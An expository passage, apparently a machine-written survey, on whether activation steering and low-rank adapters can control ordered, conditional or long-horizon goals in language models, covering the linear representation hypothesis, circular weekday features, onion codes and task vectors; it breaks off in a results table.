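# Limits of Linear Steering for Compositional and Long-Horizon Goals

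## What steering is, and what it would mean to steer a goal

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a trained neural network's behaviour without changing its weights. A fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, is added to the network's internal activations while it runs. A closely related method trains a very small extra module and freezes the rest of the network. Researchers have applied both mainly to language models, where they can make text more formal, more cheerful or more flattering. These are general dispositions, but much of what people want from a language model, and even more from an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps), has parts that depend on one another. The model may have to do one task before another, stop if something goes wrong, or continue until the job is finished. It is much less clear whether such a small intervention can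 control goals of this kind.

### The residual stream and the added vector

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. The version of Llama 2 that Braun (2025) steered in his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token.

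The running vector is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text, and starts again.

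Since the layers communicate by addition, an outsider can add something too. Write h for a token's residual stream at some chosen layer, v for the steering vector and α for the steering strength:

h' = h + αv

The remaining layers then run as usual on h' instead of h.

The most common way to compute v is to subtract one average from another, which gives a mean-difference vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each training item is a multiple-choice question that appears twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once in the letter that shows its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, averaged over each set, and took the difference, v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻). Because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the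 answer, the effects of the question's topic and wording largely cancel.

Suppose each activation has just three numbers. Two formal sentences give (2, 3, 2) and (2, 5, 0), and two casual ones give (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 2). The averages are (2, 4, 1) and (2, 0, 2), so v = (0, 4, −1). The first number varied between sentences but had nothing to do with formality, so its entry in v is 0. With α = 0.5, a new token at (5, 1, 3) moves to (5, 3, 2.5). A token at (−1, 6, 0), which is already formal by this measure, moves to (−1, 8, −0.5). Both receive the same push of (0, 2, −0.5). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the method's major limitations that the addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine how the steered model will behave.

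The recipe relies on some form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. Early results were encouraging. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each vector from a single pair of prompts and added it to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the best layer, a "weddings" vector put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, against about 2% without it. Counting words is a lenient test. When another model judged whether completions were about a given topic, relevance rose by 5 to 20% for every topic but one.

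Panickssery and colleagues then tested seven behaviours that matter for safety. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. In the same test, adding the sycophancy vector did not raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

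A larger α can strengthen the behaviour, but it can also make the model's answers less coherent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied the strength and measured the model's preference for the target concept and its ability to answer the task coherently. Preference rose roughly linearly and then flattened. Coherent task performance was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. A steering result therefore means little without the strength used and the coherence of the text at that strength.

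### Low-rank adapters

The small trained module that comes up most often is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A layer's weight matrix W₀ turns an input x into W₀x. The adapter freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

h = W₀x + BAx

Training changes only A and B. The rank r is the number of rows in A and the number of columns in B. For a square matrix of side 4,096, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288.

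At rank one, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, and the adapter adds b multiplied by the weighted sum a·x. In this example, b is (0, 4, −1), the same direction as before, a is (0.1, 0, 0), and x is, for simplicity, the token's stream. For the token at (5, 1, 3), the weighted sum is 0.5, so the adapter adds (0, 2, −0.5), exactly what steering added. For the token at (−1, 6, 0), the sum is −0.1, so the adapter adds a small vector in the opposite direction. If a token's first number is zero, the adapter adds nothing. A constant steering vector has no counterpart to a, so it adds the same amount to every token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

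Trained adapters do not always use much of this freedom. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what several adapters added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage. The 40 additions nearly always lay along a single line, though their size and sign could vary with the token. In diffusion transformers, which are networks used to generate images and video, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* found no detectable advantage for an adapter over constant vectors of the same total size.

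Adding a constant vector need not have a constant effect, because the layers above the insertion point are nonlinear and combine αv with whatever else is in the stream. The same vector can therefore lead to different words in different contexts, and any argument that a fixed vector can steer a goal depends on this.

### Reading information and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of those activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can use.

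Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) ran models on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and then on prompts with shuffled example answers. They replaced one attention head's output in the shuffled run with its average output from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. If it recovers, the patched activation has a causal role in producing that answer.

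A sparse autoencoder is trained separately from the model to learn a dictionary of many thousands of features, and it approximates each activation using only a handful of them. An experimenter can then delete or amplify one feature at a time. The approximation loses some information, so good practice includes checking how much.

Probing a model is much easier than controlling it, and a successful probe does not show that its direction can be used for steering. The probe may be reading a by-product that no later layer uses, in which case changing it would not affect behaviour. Or the direction may carry several things at once, so that shifting the activation along it disrupts the others. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates three claims that are often made together. Weak decodability means that a probe works on inputs like those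 it was trained on. Strong decodability means that it still works, without retraining, when the experimenter changes the situation. Steerability means that shifting the activation along the probe's direction changes behaviour as a real change in the situation would.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, directly tested the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's answer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Over five repetitions, deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for the same number of features that ranked high only on probe alignment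 and 1.0% for random features. The shared features' larger effect is partly a result of selection, because sensitivity was one of the criteria for choosing them, so the weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, but none of the 29 steering configurations tested on 1,273 questions produced a gain. The same code did steer refusal, so a simple bug is unlikely. The probe's signal was weak, though, since always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%.

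Steering can also work where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on 12 simple tasks, for 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, steering worked even though the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to intermediate activations, could not find the right answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. A trained nonlinear probe did recover the answer in five of the ten, so the gap is partly due to the weakness of the logit lens. Still, whether a probe can read a plan inside a model may not predict whether steering can change it.

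### Goals with structure

A constant vector can easily steer a model to "be formal" because the instruction applies in much the same way to every token. The model does not need to keep track of how formal it has been or work out which formality comes next. A structured goal, however, depends on how its parts relate, so a list of the parts does not determine the goal. Three demands of structured goals illustrate this.

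Some goals depend on the order of their steps. "Fetch the key, then open the door" and "open the door, then fetch the key" have the same parts but call for different behaviour. Vector addition gives the same sum in either order, so the sum of a key vector and a door vector cannot by itself specify which step comes first. The order would have to come from somewhere else, such as the timing of the additions or what the model has learned about doors.

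Another is condition, as in "ask first if the file is shared". The right action depends on the situation, so a vector fails if it makes the model ask every time or never makes it ask. Some designs handle the condition outside the vector. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used steering vectors to induce particular reasoning behaviours in a base model, and a classifier derived from a second model to decide when to trigger each one. If such a hybrid respects a condition, that success is due to the whole system rather than to the vectors alone.

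The last is persistence with revision, which means keeping the aim fixed while changing the steps towards it. An agent that finds the drawer empty should look for the key elsewhere, and one that finds the door already open should drop the key and walk through. This gets harder as the horizon (the number of dependent steps in the task) grows, because an early mistake alters everything after it.

### Selecting and specifying

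A steering vector could produce structured behaviour in two ways. It could select, by switching on something the model can already compute, or it could specify, by supplying the content of a particular goal or plan.

The clearest example of selecting comes from Todd and colleagues. They summed the outputs of the causally important heads into a function vector and added it to prompts that contained no examples. Average accuracy over six word-level tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They argue that the vector triggers a procedure the model already has, rather than performing the task itself, and they tested it on questions the model could answer when given ten examples. Nadaf similarly found that steering worked best on tasks a model could already partly do unsteered, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Selecting could still be powerful, since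 a vector that starts a planning routine might be enough if the model already has a competent one.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) provides evidence that vectors have trouble supplying content. On a 100-point scale for how well answers showed the target, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits scored 90.8, and a plain prompt scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering shifts dispositions and does not inject knowledge. But the model already knew enough about these figures to play them when prompted, so steering may have failed to select something complicated rather than failed to add knowledge. With one model and one layer, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

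Steering vectors can also do more than select. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) searched for vectors that would each make a small GPT-2 write one chosen sentence. With vectors added in the middle layers, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, even when the vector was added only at the first token. A few hundred numbers can evidently encode quite specific content. But each vector encoded one fixed string, whereas a model that keeps a goal when circumstances change has to adapt what it writes.

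### What would count as control

A right answer is weak evidence that steering changed the state a model computes from, because a vector can push the model towards an output without changing that state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, devised a test that distinguishes the two effects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a series of moves and write down the state after each, where part of the state depends on the order of the moves. Then they altered the model's internal record of one state and left the visible text alone. If the model computes from the altered state, its next line should be the result of applying the next move to that state. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they kept the edit but swapped the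 next move, the result changed to match the new move.

The successful edit was itself an addition, made from differences between average activations. But the case was favourable, because the edit depended on the current state, was applied at a single token, and was made in a model trained to write down its state. A function vector on the first version of the task also produced the desired next state in 64% of held-out cases, so the two interventions would have looked similar if judged only by right answers. However, at most 13% of the function vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the part of the activation where the state was stored.

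Controlling a goal would likewise mean that one fixed intervention leads to different, correct actions as the situation changes. For example, the agent should go to the key's new location if the key is moved, and ask if the file is marked as shared. The intervention should work at a strength that leaves the text coherent, and should work better than random vectors of the same length. If the model would also pursue the goal when asked in words, success is evidence that steering can select a goal. Showing that steering can specify a goal would require more, such as a method that builds vectors for new plans, where changing one step of the plan changes only the matching step of the behaviour.

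A vector would provide evidence against control if it made a model mention keys and doors without getting their order right, or if the steered model started a task well but went off task after a few steps while a prompted model continued. A single failure is weak evidence, because another layer, strength or method of finding the vector might have worked. The evidence gets stronger as more of these options are tried, but only a mathematical proof can rule out every vector.

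## Whether concepts are stored as directions

A mean-difference vector is useful only if the difference it captures means much the same thing in new text as it did in the examples. The linear representation hypothesis would explain why that happens. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which treats an activation h as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ

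A feature is a property of the input, such as being about dogs. Its vector aᵢ is the same for every text, and the number xᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present.

Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. One clear counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of those represented as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore argue that a testable claim has to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The dataset can matter a great deal. With GloVe, an early set of word vectors, adding a difference vector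 reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the type "man is to woman as king is to what?" on one test, and under 30% on a larger one.

### Storing, reading and changing

People who call a concept linear may mean that the network stores it as a direction, that a linear probe can read it, or that adding a vector changes it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separated these senses and pointed out that nobody had made clear how they were related.

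The direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction that reads it, even in a network that stores everything linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature a representation vector a, which is added to the activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector b, which reads the feature back. In their example, the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". The probes (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy each give 1 on their own feature and 0 on the other. A text with one unit of each feature has the activation (2, 1), and both probes read 1.

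To make the text more about cats, an experimenter could add the cat representation vector. The activation becomes (3, 1), the cat reading rises to 2, and the happy reading stays at 1. Adding the cat probe instead gives (3, 0), which raises the cat reading to 3 but lowers the happy reading to 0. An accurate probe can therefore be a poor steering vector. A mean-difference vector can also affect the happy reading, because it would contain some of the happy vector if the cat examples happened to be happier.

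*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) traces the mismatch to steering vectors and probes being different kinds of object. If someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation and adjusts the rest of the network to compensate, the model behaves as before. But to keep the same effect, a steering vector's first entry has to double, while a probe's first entry has to halve. Both are lists of d numbers, so code will accept one in place of the other, but treating them as the same object requires a further assumption about how to measure lengths and angles.

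### Evidence for directions

Some of the best-known probing evidence comes from OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy in the middle of the network. The model encoded the board linearly, but by player rather than by color, so a failed probe may reflect a poor choice of feature.

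Interventions test more directly whether a model uses the information a probe reads. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Svete and colleagues (2023) erased most of the information about grammatical number by removing a linear subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent). In two language models, they could also set the value of at least one concept in the next generated word. Other researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, and Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that steered the model's text towards the Golden Gate Bridge when amplified.

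Refusal is the example that steering researchers cite most readily. Arditi and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector for refusal. In one intervention they added it to activations, and in another they removed each activation's component along it. Both interventions worked, which they took as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues, who re-examine this work, accept both results but note that the vector's length matters for addition and not for removal, so the two experiments support slightly different claims.

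Park and colleagues supplied a mathematical account that joins reading to steering. At the last layer, a language model compares the final activation λ with an output vector γ(y) for each word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The relative odds of two words then depend on one difference:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference on the right is a linear probe for gender. Adding αv to λ changes the log-odds by αv·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is proportional to α. A good v should also leave unrelated choices unchanged, such as whether the next word is English or French. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this condition causal selectivity.

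Finding such a v requires a way to decide which concepts are perpendicular. The ordinary dot product cannot determine this, because stretching the output vectors and shrinking the activations to match would change the angles without changing any probability. Park and colleagues defined a "causal inner product" under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and estimated it from the covariance of the output vectors, Cov(γ). The average difference γ̄ between word pairs such as king and queen then serves as a probe, and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ is the matching steering vector. In LLaMA-2, differences between such pairs were more parallel to the estimated concept direction than those between random pairs.

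This theory applies only at the last layer, where only a matrix and a softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) remain. Most steering happens earlier, and Lee and colleagues point out that probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers, though nobody has yet explained why. The observed right angles are also weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that they appear almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them, and even random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

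The weak form still has plenty of support, but its successes provide little evidence about other concepts. Lee and colleagues describe a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which relations had a linear form when their members often appeared together in training text, as with country and capital, but not when the pairings were rarer, as with company and chief executive. If frequency matters in the same way for goals, a newly invented plan is less likely to have a ready-made direction than a familiar tone or attitude.

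### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar dictionary vectors from a sparse autoencoder and tested whether each group's activations could be split into simpler features that varied independently or never occurred together. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and years all ranked in the 28 hardest to split this way. Each formed a circle in calendar order when plotted in two dimensions.

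Engels and colleagues tested whether models used the circles by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then fitted a circle to the activations at the day's token, replaced the original day's point with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the entire layer from a run with the other day. When they tried points at many angles and distances from the centre, the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

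A circle in the activations does not show that the model calculates by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the other way, it tended to answer 14. The month circle is present at the word "August", but it does not reappear at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model computes the sum.

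The model also uses circles to compute the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. The finding therefore corrects the account of how the model uses the calendar, but does not refute the case for multi-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues reported finding few other interpretable features of this kind and did not know why. The survey by Lee and colleagues adds spirals, which researchers have reported for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table.

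### Order stored as size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code in which different pieces of information share the same directions, whereas a circle occupies its own plane. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks encoded each token's position in the sequence as a magnitude.

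Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the first three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes (1.01, 0.1). The first coordinate is larger, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), where the second coordinate, B's, is larger. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations, because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next. No linear probe can read the second token directly, because every direction mixes contributions from all the positions.

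They first tested the linear alternative by searching for a separate subspace for each position and swapping its contents between sequences. The swap produced the intended sequence 91% of the time with 512 units and 100% of the time with 1,024, but never with 48 or 64. For the two small networks, they instead added the new token's vector minus the old token's, scaled for the position, which worked 83% and 87% of the time. This intervention also worked in 94% of cases on the largest network, whose code was linear, so its success does not by itself identify an onion code. The failure of the subspace search is stronger evidence, especially since the search did work on small control networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs.

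The successful intervention worked by adding a vector. In the example, changing the second token from B to A means adding (0.1, −0.1), but the right vector is different if the second token is already A or if the target is the third token. Steering by addition is therefore possible even in this counterexample to the strong form, as long as the experimenter knows the sequence's current contents. No single fixed vector will make the second token A in every sequence.

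These networks were small and their task was simple, and an onion code is better suited to recalling items in sequence than to looking them up in any order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar when many features must fit into limited space, but did not test this.

### How many features fit

They attribute the onion code partly to lack of room, because a separate direction for each symbol at each position would mean about 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space. Whether that is too many depends on how the network reads those directions. Garg and colleagues asked how many neurons, d, a layer needs to store m features when at most k of them are active at once.

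Their setting assumes linear storage, as in the sum at the start of this section, with every feature value between −1 and 1. A decoder must recover every feature to within an error ε, for every combination of k active features. If the decoder can be non-linear, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Such a decoder searches for the smallest set of feature values that add up to the observed activation.

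A linear decoder has no way to search. It reads feature i as a weighted sum:

bᵢ·h = xᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of xⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features

The second part is interference. If every overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is below ε/k, then k active features cannot raise the error above ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by no more than about √(log m / d), so keeping the overlaps below ε/k takes about k² log m / ε² dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions can do much better, since any linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons. Giving each probe a threshold and a standard activation function does not remove this requirement.

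If the logarithms are ignored, going from 10 active features to 20 therefore roughly doubles the neurons a non-linear decoder needs and roughly quadruples those a linear decoder needs. For the recurrent networks, with nine active features out of 270, k log(m/k) is about 31 and k² log m is about 450. The 64-unit networks that used the onion code fall between these figures, and the 512-unit networks with linear codes are above both. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theorem does not specify constant factors and also covers combinations of features that never occur in this task.

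The total number of features enters only through its logarithm, so a layer can hold exponentially many of them. Lack of space is therefore a poor reason to doubt that plans could have their own directions. But the theorem describes an ideal arrangement of vectors, and training may not give any particular plan a direction. The theorem also doesn't cover strong steering. Adding αaᵢ changes the reading of every other feature j by α(bⱼ·aᵢ), so interference grows with α, and a large α takes the feature outside the range the theorem assumes. This may be one reason heavily steered text becomes incoherent.

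### A wider meaning of "linear"

Chris Olah, who helped to popularise the hypothesis, responded to the weekday circles in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He argued that the original definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cares about the second, which requires that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to its scale. A circle can satisfy both conditions if each day is a ray from the centre and a stronger "Tuesday" lies further out. Engels and colleagues accept this, and describe their circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Onion codes are harder to reconcile with Olah's definition because the scale of a vector encodes position instead of intensity.

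The reply is consistent with much of the research that relies on the hypothesis, including steering towards a fixed value, because "Tuesday" is still a direction. But it implies that not every meaningful change to a multi-dimensional feature has a single direction. "One day later" is a movement from one ray to the next, so its direction depends on the starting day.

Olah suggested that the case for a continuous feature would be stronger if a phrase like "midnight on Tuesday" fell between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had seen such shifts in Mistral 7B, where "very late" moved a day towards the next one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The clock times shifted the days by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced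 shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by between one and two hours. Apparently, time of day has its own direction, and few activations lie on the arcs between days.

This makes the strength of a push harder to choose. When Gupta and colleagues moved around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

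### Why a fixed vector cannot mean "one day later"

Following Engels and colleagues, we can place day n at (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)), with Monday as day 0. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.623, 0.782), so the vector from Monday to Tuesday is v = (−0.377, 0.782). The table shows the result of adding v to each day, where the angle of the sum determines the new day.

| Start | Position | After adding v | Nearest day by angle |
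|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.623, 0.782) | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | (0.623, 0.782) | (0.247, 1.564) | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | (−0.223, 0.975) | (−0.599, 1.757) | Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.901, 0.434) | (−1.277, 1.216) | Thursday |
| Friday | (−0.901, −0.434) | (−1.277, 0.348) | Thursday |
| Saturday | (−0.223, −0.975) | (−0.599, −0.193) | Friday |
| Sunday | (0.623, −0.782) | (0.247, 0.000) | Monday |

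Three days advance correctly, two stay where they are, and two go backwards. A different v would not solve the problem, because adding any vector pulls every point towards that vector's angle, so days on one side of it move forwards and days on the other side move backwards. The seven steps from each day to the next form a closed loop and sum to zero, so the mean-difference recipe, applied evenly to all seven days, would give the zero vector in this plane.

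A rotation by one seventh of a turn does advance every day:

(x, y) → (0.623x − 0.782y, 0.782x + 0.623y)

If the days are evenly spaced on a unit circle, advancing one day moves Monday by (−0.377, 0.782) and Friday by (0.678, −0.541). A constant vector cannot produce this change because it depends on the current day. A rank-2 adapter could if the circle is centred on zero, since the change is then a linear function of two coordinates. Gupta and colleagues instead subtracted the average activation for the current day and added the point they wanted, which means using a different vector for each starting day.

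The argument applies only to moving the stored day within its plane. A fixed vector added elsewhere might trigger a "next day" routine that the model already has, as Todd and colleagues' function vectors triggered antonyms. Later layers would then compute the next day, which adding a fixed vector within the plane could not do.

### What this means for steering goals

Steering needs only a usable direction for the target behaviour at the layer where the vector is added, so it can work even if the strong form is false. The refusal experiments would be just as informative if the model stored weekdays in some entirely different way. Smith later wrote that his essay should have called the strong form wrong outright, but he still considers it fairly uncontroversial that networks represent some things as directions.

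Some concepts have directions, but that is no reason to expect that plans do. A plan could be encoded like the onion, where the right change depends on what is already there. It could also consist of several features whose relations matter. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes combining features in a weighted sum, which does not by itself record which feature goes with which, or in what order. Or there may be no stored plan to change. Smith contrasts a chess program that ranks moves by an explicit rule with one that ranks them by searching many lines of play. In the second program, the reason for a move may not exist as a separate item anywhere. One reader of his essay concluded that the goals of agents might be like this. If so, no direction would stand for the goal, and a vector could alter what an agent does only by influencing the process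 that produces its choices.

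## What one added vector can and cannot compute

Even if every part of a plan had its own direction, summing those directions would lose the order of the parts. This is harmless when the parts have no order, as when someone adds a vector for formality to one for cheerfulness. But in an example from *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, the sum is the same for a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. *Plan Arithmetic* (2019), which trains plan vectors so that they can be added, acknowledges that these vectors cannot represent the order of tasks.

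### Binding parts to places

One remedy uses a different matrix for each place in the order. To store the ordered pair (x, y), a network can compute

r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. Let key be (1, 0, 0, 0) and door be (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B move its entries two places to the right. "Key then door" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "door then key" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), while the plain sum is (1, 1, 0, 0) for both. Repeating the operation can store a tree, such as a goal with subgoals. Attention layers do something similar, since each head passes what it copies through its own matrix, although the survey warns that the analogy is inexact.

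A single added vector can therefore encode order, because r is a vector. But "door" has two directions, one for each position, and the experimenter has to use the right one. A mean-difference vector computed from texts in which the door sometimes comes first and sometimes second would blend the two directions.

Tensor methods store every product of an entry of x with an entry of y in a grid written xyᵀ. "Key then door" puts a 1 in row 1, column 2, and "door then key" puts it in row 2, column 1. Multiplying the grid by y recovers x, up to a scale factor. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers produce a grid of 16.8 million, which would have to be compressed to fit in the residual stream. Evidence that trained networks store such products is mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was largely negative, while some recurrent networks showed signs of doing so.

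A transformer can also spread a relation across tokens. In a text that puts the key in a box and a coin in a drawer, the tokens for "key" and "box" might carry matching tags, while "coin" and "drawer" carry a different matching pair. Feng and Steinhardt found tags of roughly this kind in language models. Only the match matters, so the tags could be effectively random from one text to the next, and then no fixed direction would represent "the key is in the box". To make the model represent the key as being in the drawer, an experimenter would have to read the drawer's tag in that text and copy it to the key.

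### A vector that acts as one worked example

Binding concerns what a vector can store. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated which mappings from inputs to outputs a vector can produce. They studied task vectors, which are activations recorded at the last arrow of a prompt with worked examples, such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →". When an experimenter inserts a task vector at the arrow of a prompt without examples, such as "big →", the model often performs the task. Dong and colleagues conjecture that the inserted vector acts like a single worked example blended from the original ones.

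They worked out the consequences in a simplified transformer with linear attention, which weights tokens by plain dot products and leaves out the softmax. The model's task is to infer a linear map from examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ. Up to a constant factor, one attention layer estimates the map as

W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and predicts Wx for a new input x. Each example contributes its output in proportion to the dot product of its input with the new one.

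A task vector replaces all these examples with one blend. If the blending weights are βᵢ, its input is x* = Σβᵢxᵢ and its output is y* = Σβᵢyᵢ. The estimated map is now

W = y*x*ᵀ, so Wx = y*(x*·x)

This is a rank-one matrix. Every prediction lies along y*, and the new input can change only its length and sign.

A rank-one matrix cannot do some simple tasks, such as swapping x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). If W = baᵀ, then Wx = a₁b and Wy = a₂b. For Wx to equal y, b must be a non-zero multiple of (0, 1), and for Wy to equal x, it must be a non-zero multiple of (1, 0). No vector satisfies both conditions, so the swap is impossible.

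The same reasoning covers any two non-zero vectors x and y. If W swaps them, then Wx = y and Wy = x. Both outputs lie along b, so y must equal cx for some number c. Applying W twice to x then gives c²x, which equals x only if c is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap x and y only if they are identical or exact opposites.

Two separate examples would solve the original problem, because yxᵀ + xyᵀ swaps (1, 0) and (0, 1). Blending them equally gives x* = y* = (1, 1), and the resulting map sends both inputs to (1, 1), an even mixture of the two answers.

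### The test on Llama

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B by combining tasks with their inverses. For example, the right answer to "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". The table shows accuracy with a task vector and, in the last column, with ten ordinary examples in the prompt.

| Task | Forward, vector | Reverse, vector | Combined, vector | Combined, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
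| Lower case to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English to Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Present tense to gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
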